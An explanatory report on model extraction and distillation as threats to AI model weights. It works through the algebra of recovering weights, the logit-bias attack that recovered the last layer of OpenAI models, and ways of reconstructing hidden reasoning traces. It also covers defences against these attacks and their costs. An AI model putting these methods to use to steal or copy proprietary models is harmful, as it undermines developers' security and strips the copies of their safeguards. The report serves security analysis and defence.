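Model extraction, the fourth of RAND's AI-specific vectors, means calculating a model's weights from its answers. This takes little more than school algebra for a simple model, but researchers have so far recovered only the last layer of a production language model.

### Solving for the weights

Suppose a website estimates the price of a used car as w1 × age + w2 × mileage + b, and keeps w1, w2 and b secret. A visitor who enters an age and a mileage of zero gets b. If they raise the age to one year, the price changes by w1, and if they raise the mileage by one mile instead, it changes by w2. Three queries reveal the whole model, because it has three unknown numbers and each answer gives one equation.

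Logistic regression, a common method for sorting things into two classes, passes the result of the same kind of formula through a curve. Its confidence p that an input belongs to a class is 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each query again yields a linear equation. With d inputs, the unknowns are the d weights and b, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to find them.

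Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method on a commercial service in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own Amazon accounts, then attacked them as an outsider would. Copying one logistic regression took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. They also used a different method to copy models hosted by a second company, BigML. These were decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, and copying them took up to 4,013 queries. All the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the time, Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models that their owners rented out. At that rate, the largest attack would have cost about $2.

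The services made this easy by returning precise confidence values. Hiding these values and returning only the predicted class made extraction harder but did not prevent it. With up to 100 times as many queries, Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several kinds of model so closely that the copies matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### What counts as a successful copy?

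In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sort attacks by how closely the copy must match the original.

| Goal | What the attacker gets | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact extraction | The same architecture and the same weight values | Impossible from answers alone for many neural networks |
| Functional equivalence | The same answer to every possible input, perhaps from different weights | Possible for some small networks |
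| Fidelity | The same answers, including the mistakes, on a chosen range of inputs | Easier, but hard to perfect |
| Task accuracy | Correct answers about as often as the original | Easiest |

If an image classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky, a high-fidelity copy makes the same mistake, while a copy made for accuracy ideally labels the animal correctly. A thief who wants a useful product probably prefers accuracy. Someone who plans to attack the original, for instance by finding images that fool it, needs fidelity, because attacks that work on a faithful copy are more likely to work on the original.

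Exact extraction is impossible for many networks because different weights can produce identical answers. An attacker using RAND's vector can compute the exact weights of a logistic regression from its answers, but for most neural networks can at best compute an equivalent set, which would be just as useful.

Training a new model on the answers, as in distillation, is a poor way to get an equivalent copy. Jagielski and colleagues tried it with a small classifier for pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the same data used to train the original. The copies agreed with the original on only about 93.4% of test images, because random choices in training produce different weights each time. To get closer, an attacker has to calculate the weights directly.

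Other writers use "extraction" more broadly. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) also applies the term to stealing training data and hidden prompts, and recovering weights is only one of several methods it covers.

### Small networks

The networks that researchers have extracted most successfully use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. For example, a network with one input and one neuron might compute 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). Its output stays at zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every unit of x. An attacker who tries different values of x can find the bend and measure the slope on each side. They can't tell whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 3 and 2, because 2 × max(0, 3x − 6) gives the same answers, but any pair of weights that fits the answers produces an equivalent copy.

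A real network has many inputs and neurons, and each neuron produces its own bend. An attacker can work out the relative weights leading into a neuron by measuring how the slope changes at its bend in each input direction. Jagielski and colleagues did this for every neuron in a network with a single hidden layer, determined the missing signs separately, and then solved for the final layer with algebra.

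They also proved that no method can do this efficiently for every network. Some networks behave like combination locks and output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. A network with the equivalent of a ten-part combination, with 256 possible values for each part, would be only 30 neurons wide but could take about 10^24 queries to extract. Training probably doesn't often produce such networks, but because they can exist, every efficient attack has to rely on some assumption about its target.

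Deeper networks are harder to extract because the attacker sees each layer only through the layers around it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats the problem like breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses inputs to work out a secret key. The attacker has one advantage here, because neural networks are designed mainly to be accurate and not, like ciphers, to resist such attacks. The method recovered a network with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries in less than an hour of computing.

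Later progress was less impressive than it looks from the headline numbers. In 2024, researchers reported extracting a network with 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the size of every weight and needed only to find whether it was positive or negative. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice, earlier methods for finding the sizes had generally failed beyond the third layer. One reason was that bends caused by deeper layers looked like bends from the layer under attack.

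Liu and colleagues filtered out those misleading bends and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using only the answers. On 73% of the input space, the copies' answers were within 0.036% of the originals'. The advance was in depth rather than size, since each hidden layer had just eight neurons and the largest network copied this closely had about 25,000 weights, fewer than the network extracted in 2020. The attacker also had to know the architecture, choose the input numbers freely, and see the complete output calculated with 64-bit arithmetic.

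Hardly any of these conditions hold for a commercial language model. Its inputs are tokens, so an attacker can't change one by a tiny amount to measure a slope. It contains components that the ReLU attacks can't handle, its outputs are less precise, and it is much larger.

### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided most of these obstacles by starting with the network's last layer instead of its first. In a typical language model, the earlier layers turn a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer is linear and multiplies that vector by a matrix to produce the logits.

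Let l be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and h the length of the hidden vector, also known as the hidden dimension. If g is the hidden vector for a prompt and W is the final matrix, with l rows and h columns, the logits are

z = W g

The vocabulary size l is usually much larger than the hidden dimension h. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. Each answer consists of l logits, but only h numbers determine them, so every possible list of logits is a linear combination of the same h columns of W.

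Suppose an attacker collects the logits for n different prompts as the columns of a table Q. Then Q = W H, where H contains the n hidden vectors. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. The rank of Q can't exceed the hidden dimension h, because W and H each have rank at most h. With enough varied prompts, it will almost always equal h. The attacker can therefore find h by sending prompts until new answers are combinations of old ones, then counting the independent answers.

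The table shows this for a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. An outsider sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The secret hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The logit for token D on prompt 1 is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. Neither of the first two columns of logits is a multiple of the other, but the third is twice the first plus the second. A fourth prompt would also give some combination of the first two. The matrix of logits therefore has rank 2, so the attacker knows that the hidden dimension is 2 without seeing any weights.

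The first two columns of logits also give the attacker a version of W, namely W G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix made from the first two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G, so they can't recover W. A model with the attacker's matrix and the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) would give the same logits for the three prompts. Carlini and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity affects ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so further queries can't remove it.

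G contains h × h unknown numbers, so in the example, where W has ten weights, four numbers remain undetermined. Quantisation might help an attacker narrow them down, because most choices of G would produce weights outside the limited set of values a quantised model can use. But finding the right G this way is computationally very hard in general, and nobody has shown that it works on a real model.

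Real logits are rounded, so no answer is an exact combination of others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data. Ranked from largest to smallest, the contributions drop sharply after the number of directions reaches the model's hidden dimension. The researchers tested the method on six open models, whose dimensions are known. For five of them, the estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

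### From a few probabilities to all the logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, to make the model prefer or avoid certain words.

A large bias can push an unlikely token into the visible top five. A log-probability equals the logit minus a term that is the same for every token in that answer, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that term. The attacker can also subtract the bias they added. Each query therefore gives the logits of four tokens relative to that of a fifth. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs at least as many prompts as the model's hidden dimension.

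OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

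OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct. For ada and babbage, the typical error in the recovered weights was below 0.0007, measured after the researchers used the true weights to correct for the unknown G, which a real attacker couldn't do. The researchers also showed that a model's outputs can reveal which of two standard methods it uses to rescale the hidden vector before the last layer. For ada and babbage, the result was only what they expected, because almost all of GPT-3's architecture came from GPT-2. The researchers later deleted the data from the attack.

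Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the sharp drop between 4,600 and 4,650. But they estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, arguing that faulty outputs would inflate the measurement and that developers usually choose powers of two. They guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, like other models of that width.

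The measurement is stronger evidence than the guesses based on it. OpenAI doesn't always choose powers of two, as babbage-002's 1,536 dimensions show. Carlini and colleagues had a confirmed figure for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request, so outsiders can't use it to check the estimate. Even a correct hidden dimension wouldn't determine the model's total size, since a model can contain many parameters that it doesn't use for every token.

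### How providers changed their APIs

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The changes made the attack harder or more expensive but didn't remove its cause, since the last layer still turns a short vector into a long list of logits.

Providers can choose among several defences:

- **Removing the bias option.** Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Customers would lose a useful feature, though a list of forbidden tokens could replace part of it.
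- **Refusing to combine biases with log-probabilities.** This makes the attack roughly ten times more expensive. An attacker can still raise and lower biases until the most likely token changes, and so work out the logits from the text alone.
- **Adding noise to the logits.** Enough noise prevents the attack, but it can also make the model less useful.
- **Adding false dimensions to the last layer.** The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.
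- **Changing the architecture.** A last layer without the bottleneck would stop the attack completely, but the developer would have to train a new model.

Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of extraction without log-probabilities. They estimated that it would cost more than $16,000 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with a few hundred dollars with log-probabilities. That price would deter a curious student but not a state or a rival company, so the defence depends partly on the last layer having little value.

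In 2026, production APIs still typically returned log-probabilities for only the top 5 or 20 tokens, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026). *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) also gives 20 as the usual maximum. Twenty values are far too few to reveal a hidden dimension in the thousands, unless the attacker can choose which tokens appear. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might make this possible, such as those that control how randomly a model picks its next token. Providers therefore need to consider API features in combination, since the bias option and the log-probabilities had each seemed harmless.

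### How far is one layer from the whole model?

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 10,000 has 100,000 × 10,000 = 1 billion weights in its final matrix. If the whole model has a trillion weights, the final matrix is 0.1% of the model. The unknown G accounts for 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million numbers, so a tenth of that 0.1% stays undetermined.

The final matrix's share of a model's weights usually shrinks as models grow, because developers add layers and widen them without enlarging the vocabulary in proportion. The matrix made up about 1.9% of the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion weights, and 0.4% of the largest, which has 65 billion.

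No method can recover all the remaining layers from a handful of queries, because the answers must carry at least as much information as the weights. Suppose a trillion weights take up 16 bits each and nobody can compress them further. They contain 16 trillion bits in total, so if each answer carries 16,000 bits, an attacker needs at least 16 trillion ÷ 16,000 = 1 billion queries.

An answer of 16,000 bits is a generous assumption for plain text. Choosing one token from 100,000 conveys at most about 16.6 bits, so the answer would need over 960 tokens, all completely unpredictable. Real text is much more predictable, so each token carries less information. If an API also returned 20 log-probabilities with every token, at 16 bits each, an answer could reach 16,000 bits in 50 tokens.

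A rich attacker might be able to afford a billion queries. RAND estimates that running a model costs under $0.005 per thousand tokens, so a billion answers of a thousand tokens each would cost less than $5 million, much less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. Hiding the queries would be harder, because sending a billion in 30 days means sending nearly 400 every second, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

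The bound is a minimum, and an actual attack might need far more. Carlini's team estimated that recovering just the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would take up to 400 million queries. Even with enough information, an attacker may be unable to calculate the weights. The last layer gives linear equations, but the earlier layers give nonlinear ones, which nobody knows how to solve for a large transformer.

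The minimum also assumes that the weights can't be compressed. If a version with 4 bits per weight is good enough for the thief, the minimum falls to 250 million queries. The minimum doesn't apply to distillation, which doesn't have to reproduce the weights.

### Has anyone got past the last layer?

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, and nobody appears to have published an extension that works on a production model since then. *From Models to Services* (November 2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, still uses their result as its example of exact extraction from a commercial service. A successful attacker might keep quiet, but academic researchers would have good reason to publish.

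Research in 2025 and 2026 has instead removed some of the assumptions behind attacks on small networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) deals with attackers who don't know the architecture. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with services that return only a label, the same restriction that Tramèr's team found slowed attackers but didn't stop them.

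Researchers have also begun to study the internal parts of transformers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) concerns a type of block found in many language models. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) covers blocks whose functions curve smoothly and so lack the sharp bends that earlier attacks relied on. The word "isolated" in the first title is an important limitation, because an API customer can't feed numbers directly into a block in the middle of a model or read its output. The other layers would be in the way, as they were in the ReLU networks.

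Theorists have also made progress on attention, which a transformer uses to relate the tokens in a prompt to one another. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover attention weights from a model's outputs alone, but describes its setting as "somewhat simplified" and says the work has no immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) covers the more realistic case in which several attention mechanisms work in parallel.

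Separate theoretical work examines when an outsider can efficiently learn a whole language model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies models whose behaviour has a simple mathematical structure, including hidden Markov models, an older type of language model. A later proof covers models whose logits have low rank, provided the attacker can see the probability of every token, but *Identified-Set Geometry* notes that most real APIs don't provide all of these probabilities.

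Attackers can recover more of a model if they can observe more than its answers. In 2019, other researchers measured the power use of a small processor and recovered the weights of networks with many layers. Attackers can also find the sizes of a model's hidden layers by running a program on the same server. These side-channel attacks require access to the hardware or the ability to run a program on the same machine. The limits on extraction therefore apply only if the inference API is the attacker's sole source of information.

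### Why experts disagreed

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report rated the feasibility of model extraction anywhere from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND doesn't give each expert's reasons, but they could easily have had different attacks in mind. Copying a logistic regression is very easy, and so was recovering ada's last layer for $4. Recovering every weight of a frontier model through a normal API is infeasible with any published method.

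They may also have disagreed about how far to extrapolate. RAND mentions COMP128, an algorithm that mobile networks once used to authenticate phones. It was designed to keep a key secret, yet attackers could extract the key by running the algorithm repeatedly. Someone with a background in cryptography might reasonably expect neural networks to protect their weights even less well, since nobody designed them to keep the weights secret. But a phone's key is tiny compared with a trillion weights, so an attack that extracts the key may be useless against a model. Anyone who thinks first about the number of weights, and the difficulty of sending so many queries without being caught, will probably be more sceptical.

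Nothing published since 2024 supports calling it "very easy" to extract a whole frontier model. "Obviously infeasible" is also too strong, because before 2024 many people would have said the same about extracting any weights from a production language model. The counting argument rules out a cheap, quick attack on all the weights, but not a well-funded one if someone discovers how to recover the inner layers.

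### What is a partial copy worth?

RAND left open whether part of the weights would be useful to an attacker. The last layer can't answer a prompt by itself because it needs a hidden vector that only the earlier layers can produce. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of having this layer stolen. A competitor could learn the model's width and roughly estimate its total size, which might save some research but wouldn't replace the model.

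The last layer is much more useful to an attacker if the rest of the model is public. Some companies take an open model and train only a new final layer, for example to sort medical records. An attacker who knows which open model they used can run it to calculate the hidden vectors. Only W is then unknown in the equation z = W g, so G is no longer a problem and the attacker can solve for the actual weights. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack in 2021. It is a serious threat to businesses that adapt other people's models, but not to a frontier developer that trains every layer itself and keeps them all private.

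Customers can also use the last layer to identify a model, because almost every model has a different set of possible outputs. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this signature to check whether a provider has changed its model without telling anyone, or is selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. They see this as a reason not to fix the weakness. A frontier developer may see less benefit in being audited this way, but the argument is fair as long as the weakness reveals only the model's width.

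Knowledge of the last layer could also help someone train a student model, which can learn more from the probability of every possible token than from the one token the original model chose. Once an attacker has mapped the possible outputs, they can fill in a full list of probabilities after seeing only part of it. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the queries needed for each further list from 20,000 to about 800.

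## How much of a model does distillation copy?

Model distillation, the last of RAND's AI-specific vectors, produces a student model that imitates its teacher but has none of the teacher's weights. In the best published results, the student comes close to the teacher's score on one kind of problem. It learns much less about anything the attacker didn't ask the teacher about.

### Learning from probabilities

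Distillation is also an ordinary way to make models cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace a large network, or several networks working together, with a small one. Normal training uses only the right answer to each example, but they trained the small network to match all of the large network's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. A classifier might give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. From that difference, the small network can learn something about which classes the large network treats as similar.

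Probabilities this small barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues made them larger. They divided every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of 1 gives the usual probabilities, and a higher one makes them more even. At T = 2, for instance, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student trains at the same high temperature used to produce the teacher's probabilities, then runs at a temperature of 1 after training.

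Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. For distillation, it is usually written in a form like this:

L = a × T² × Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i) + (1 − a) × (−ln q_y)

The first part compares the teacher's probabilities p_i with the student's probabilities q_i, both at temperature T. The second part is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer y a low probability, at a temperature of 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much more weight on the first part. The factor T² keeps a high temperature from weakening the first part.

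Take a single token at T = 1, with only three possibilities. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum in the first part, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical. Training reduces it by raising the student's logit for the first candidate token and lowering the other two, then reduces the divergence at each later position in the dataset.

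On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. Distilling the large network (the teacher) into the small one (the student) reduced the student's errors to 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected its bias against that digit, because the teacher's probabilities for pictures of other digits had shown which of them looked a bit like a 3.

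### Learning from text

An outsider rarely gets the full probabilities, so they collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune an existing model on them, which means training it further to predict each answer token by token. In the example above, the teacher would choose the first token 70% of the time. When it does, the student's loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the answer doesn't show how likely the other two tokens were. The attacker could estimate all three probabilities by asking repeatedly, but would have to pay for every answer.

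Text has some advantages, though. The attacker can use it even if the two models divide words into tokens differently, and a long answer contains thousands of tokens to learn from. That length is one reason why reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer, are so valuable. A bare answer to a maths problem, such as 42, gives the student model hardly anything to learn from and no method for solving the next problem.

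In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a Qwen student model with 7 billion weights on a 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student solved 67.8% of the competition maths problems in MATH-500 after training on worked answers, but 31.4% after training on only the final answers. Jiang says the second score is lower than the student's score before any distillation, perhaps because the student had learned to skip steps. Its coding score didn't fall, which Jiang attributes to programs already containing the logic of their solutions.

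Records of tool use should be valuable for the same reason. They show which command an agent ran, what result it got and what it did next, including how it recovered from mistakes, all of which is missing from a final message that a bug is fixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the distillers the company caught were mainly after agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. That is good evidence that distillers want these skills, but the main experiments on distillation test maths, science and short programs, so they don't show how well an agent's skills transfer.

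### What the student still needs

A student model's weights differ from its teacher's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes students with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. Their teacher, the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, came from a base model with 671 billion, so the two sets of weights cannot match one to one. Even when both models have the same architecture, fine-tuning only adjusts the student's starting weights until its answers look more like the teacher's. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a clothing classifier still differed from the original after training on the same data.

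A distiller needs a capable base model to start from. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports how models of different sizes, trained on the same 1,000 examples, did on 30 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition. The model with 1.5 billion weights solved two problems (6.7%), and the one with 32 billion solved eleven (36.7%).

Those 1,000 examples come from *s1* by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), who suspect that a large base model already learns to reason during its original training on trillions of tokens, and that fine-tuning only brings this ability out. If they are right, a student's score after distillation overstates how much it took from the teacher. Distillation would still be a risk to the teacher's developer, because anyone can download a strong base model for free and fine-tune it on the teacher's outputs.

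The choice of questions matters too. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models answer each one and show its reasoning. They removed faulty examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they picked problems across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning traces. A student trained on the final 1,000 solved 50.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 chosen at random from the non-faulty examples. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than training on the final 1,000.

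Fine-tuning on the smaller set took 7 GPU-hours, compared with 394 for the full set. The 7 hours don't include collecting and filtering the questions or training the student's base model, but a distiller who starts from an open model can skip that training.

### From imitating ChatGPT to copying reasoning

The best-known early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), was discouraging for distillers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%, while ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time when asked again.

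Imitation training did not improve the models' factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of such knowledge, the score of a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights fell from 20 to 15 after broad imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that cheap imitation couldn't close the gap between open and closed models.

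The same LLaMA model did much better in one of their experiments, scoring 27 after training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers similar to those in the test. So even in 2023, a student could learn a narrow skill from a modest amount of well-chosen data. The later reasoning students also had well-chosen data, along with stronger base models and full reasoning traces.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Examples | Test | Student's score | Teacher's score |
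|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | LLaMA, 13 billion weights | About 87,000 conversations and answers | Natural Questions | 15 | 31 |
| Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | LLaMA, 13 billion | About 6,000, aimed at the test | Natural Questions | 27 | 31 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
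| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 | Qwen, 32 billion | 800,000 | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 800,000 | AIME 2024 | 28.9 | 79.8 |
| Jiang | Qwen3, 14 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | MATH-500 | 67.8 | 78.4 |

Muennighoff and colleagues' student model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before distillation and 15 afterwards. Its teacher solved 18, so the student closed most of the gap. The student solved 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. With so few problems, luck could explain a difference of one or two, but probably not a jump from 8 to 15.

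R1's student models were trained under the best conditions, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had all of its reasoning. An outsider who sees only an API's output would probably do worse with the same number of examples.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights that learned this way, without a teacher, scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled model scored 72.6%. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every model they tested. Their main teacher was a 14-billion-weight model that had been through the same kind of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was much stronger than its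 students, which may explain the disagreement.

The disagreement is less important for security than it seems, because an attacker can use both distillation and reinforcement learning. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. DeepSeek used only distillation for its students but says adding reinforcement learning could improve them substantially. Scores measured straight after distillation may therefore understate what an attacker who adds reinforcement learning can achieve.

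Early evidence also suggests that students copy more than the style of a reasoning trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) scored each sentence in 128 traces by its importance to the teacher and to the student. After distillation, the sentences most important to the student matched those most important to the teacher more closely. This was a first check with a single pair of models.

### Where students fall short

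R1's students fell furthest behind R1 on the harder tests. The 32-billion-weight student came within three percentage points of R1 on MATH-500 but was about nine points behind on both graduate-level science questions and LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The smallest student scored 83.9% on MATH-500 but only 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, where R1 scored 65.9%. A buyer who looked only at MATH-500 would greatly overestimate how much the smallest student had learned.

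Skills outside the training data are a bigger problem. The drop on Natural Questions shows that broad imitation can even damage a student model's existing knowledge, perhaps because the model learns to answer in a conversational style that doesn't suit the test. Hinton's student model recognised a digit that was missing from its training data, but it had the teacher's full probabilities and a very limited task. A distiller who has only the teacher's text and wants a general-purpose assistant needs to query the teacher on nearly everything the assistant should be able to do.

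Students also inherit errors. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student on 1,000 reasoning traces, of which a grading model judged only 53.6% correct. They kept the incorrect ones because they cared more about the process of reasoning than about the answers. This seems to have worked for maths, but in a subject where the student can't check its answers, it might learn the teacher's mistakes.

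The evidence on whether distillation copies a model's safeguards is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students' answers became less toxic with more imitation data, as the students learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but it gives no measurements. Both could be right, because a student can only learn refusals that are in its training data. Everyday conversations include some refusals, but a distiller's coding tasks may include none, and a distiller can easily delete any it finds.

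Some safeguards are also outside the model. When researchers at DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to get around its refusals, it gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% when a separate system screened its inputs and outputs. Distillation doesn't copy a screening system, so whoever runs the student would have to build their own. They could also remove any refusals the student had learned.

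### Hiding the reasoning

Because traces are so useful, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning and return a summary with the final answer. A distiller can still get a lot from the summaries and answers. Javaheri and colleagues gave them to a weak model, which expanded them into full traces. The expanded traces didn't have to match the hidden ones, only be as useful for training.

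The researchers first tried this with an open teacher, so they could compare the expanded traces with the real ones. After reinforcement learning, students trained on either kind improved by similar amounts. The researchers then used summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, which they found could also substantially improve a student. The companies behind all three models approved publication of the results. Javaheri and colleagues also describe a separate 2026 attack on encrypted reasoning, which some APIs return alongside an answer. The attack used a cheaper model from the same family to recover the hidden reasoning word for word.

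Other studies had similar results. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) used a model trained to reconstruct traces, and students trained with those reconstructions did better than students trained on summaries and answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students gained some ability even when trained directly on commercial models' summaries. Summaries may slow distillation, but relying on them to prevent it would be a mistake.

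The harm to ordinary users from hiding a model's reasoning is harder to measure. They can't check the full reasoning, which matters most when an answer is wrong. Jiang reports that removing the reasoning cut the teacher's own MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%. But a provider that lets the model reason first and then hides the reasoning should still be able to return the same final answer. The drop probably reflects how the experiment removed the reasoning, or how it graded what was left, more than the effect of hiding it in a real product.

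### Altering the answers

Jiang also tested several ways of changing the answers themselves. The table shows the strongest version of each. The last two columns show what share of its own score the teacher lost, which measures the harm to legitimate users. HumanEval+ is a set of programming problems.

| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Teacher's loss, MATH-500 | Teacher's loss, HumanEval+ |
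|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 23.5% | 1.2% |
| Answers limited to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 7.4% |

Paraphrasing did nothing to protect the teacher, because the student could still learn from a correct explanation in different words. It also hurt customers, since the paraphrasing model sometimes broke the code it rewrote. Deliberately wrong answers reduced the teacher's maths performance for users by almost a quarter and hardly affected the student. Jiang's attacker trained on everything it received, whereas a real one could discard many of the wrong answers by running the code or checking the maths. However, distillation may be easier between two Qwen models than between unrelated ones, so some of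 these defences might work better when the models are unrelated.

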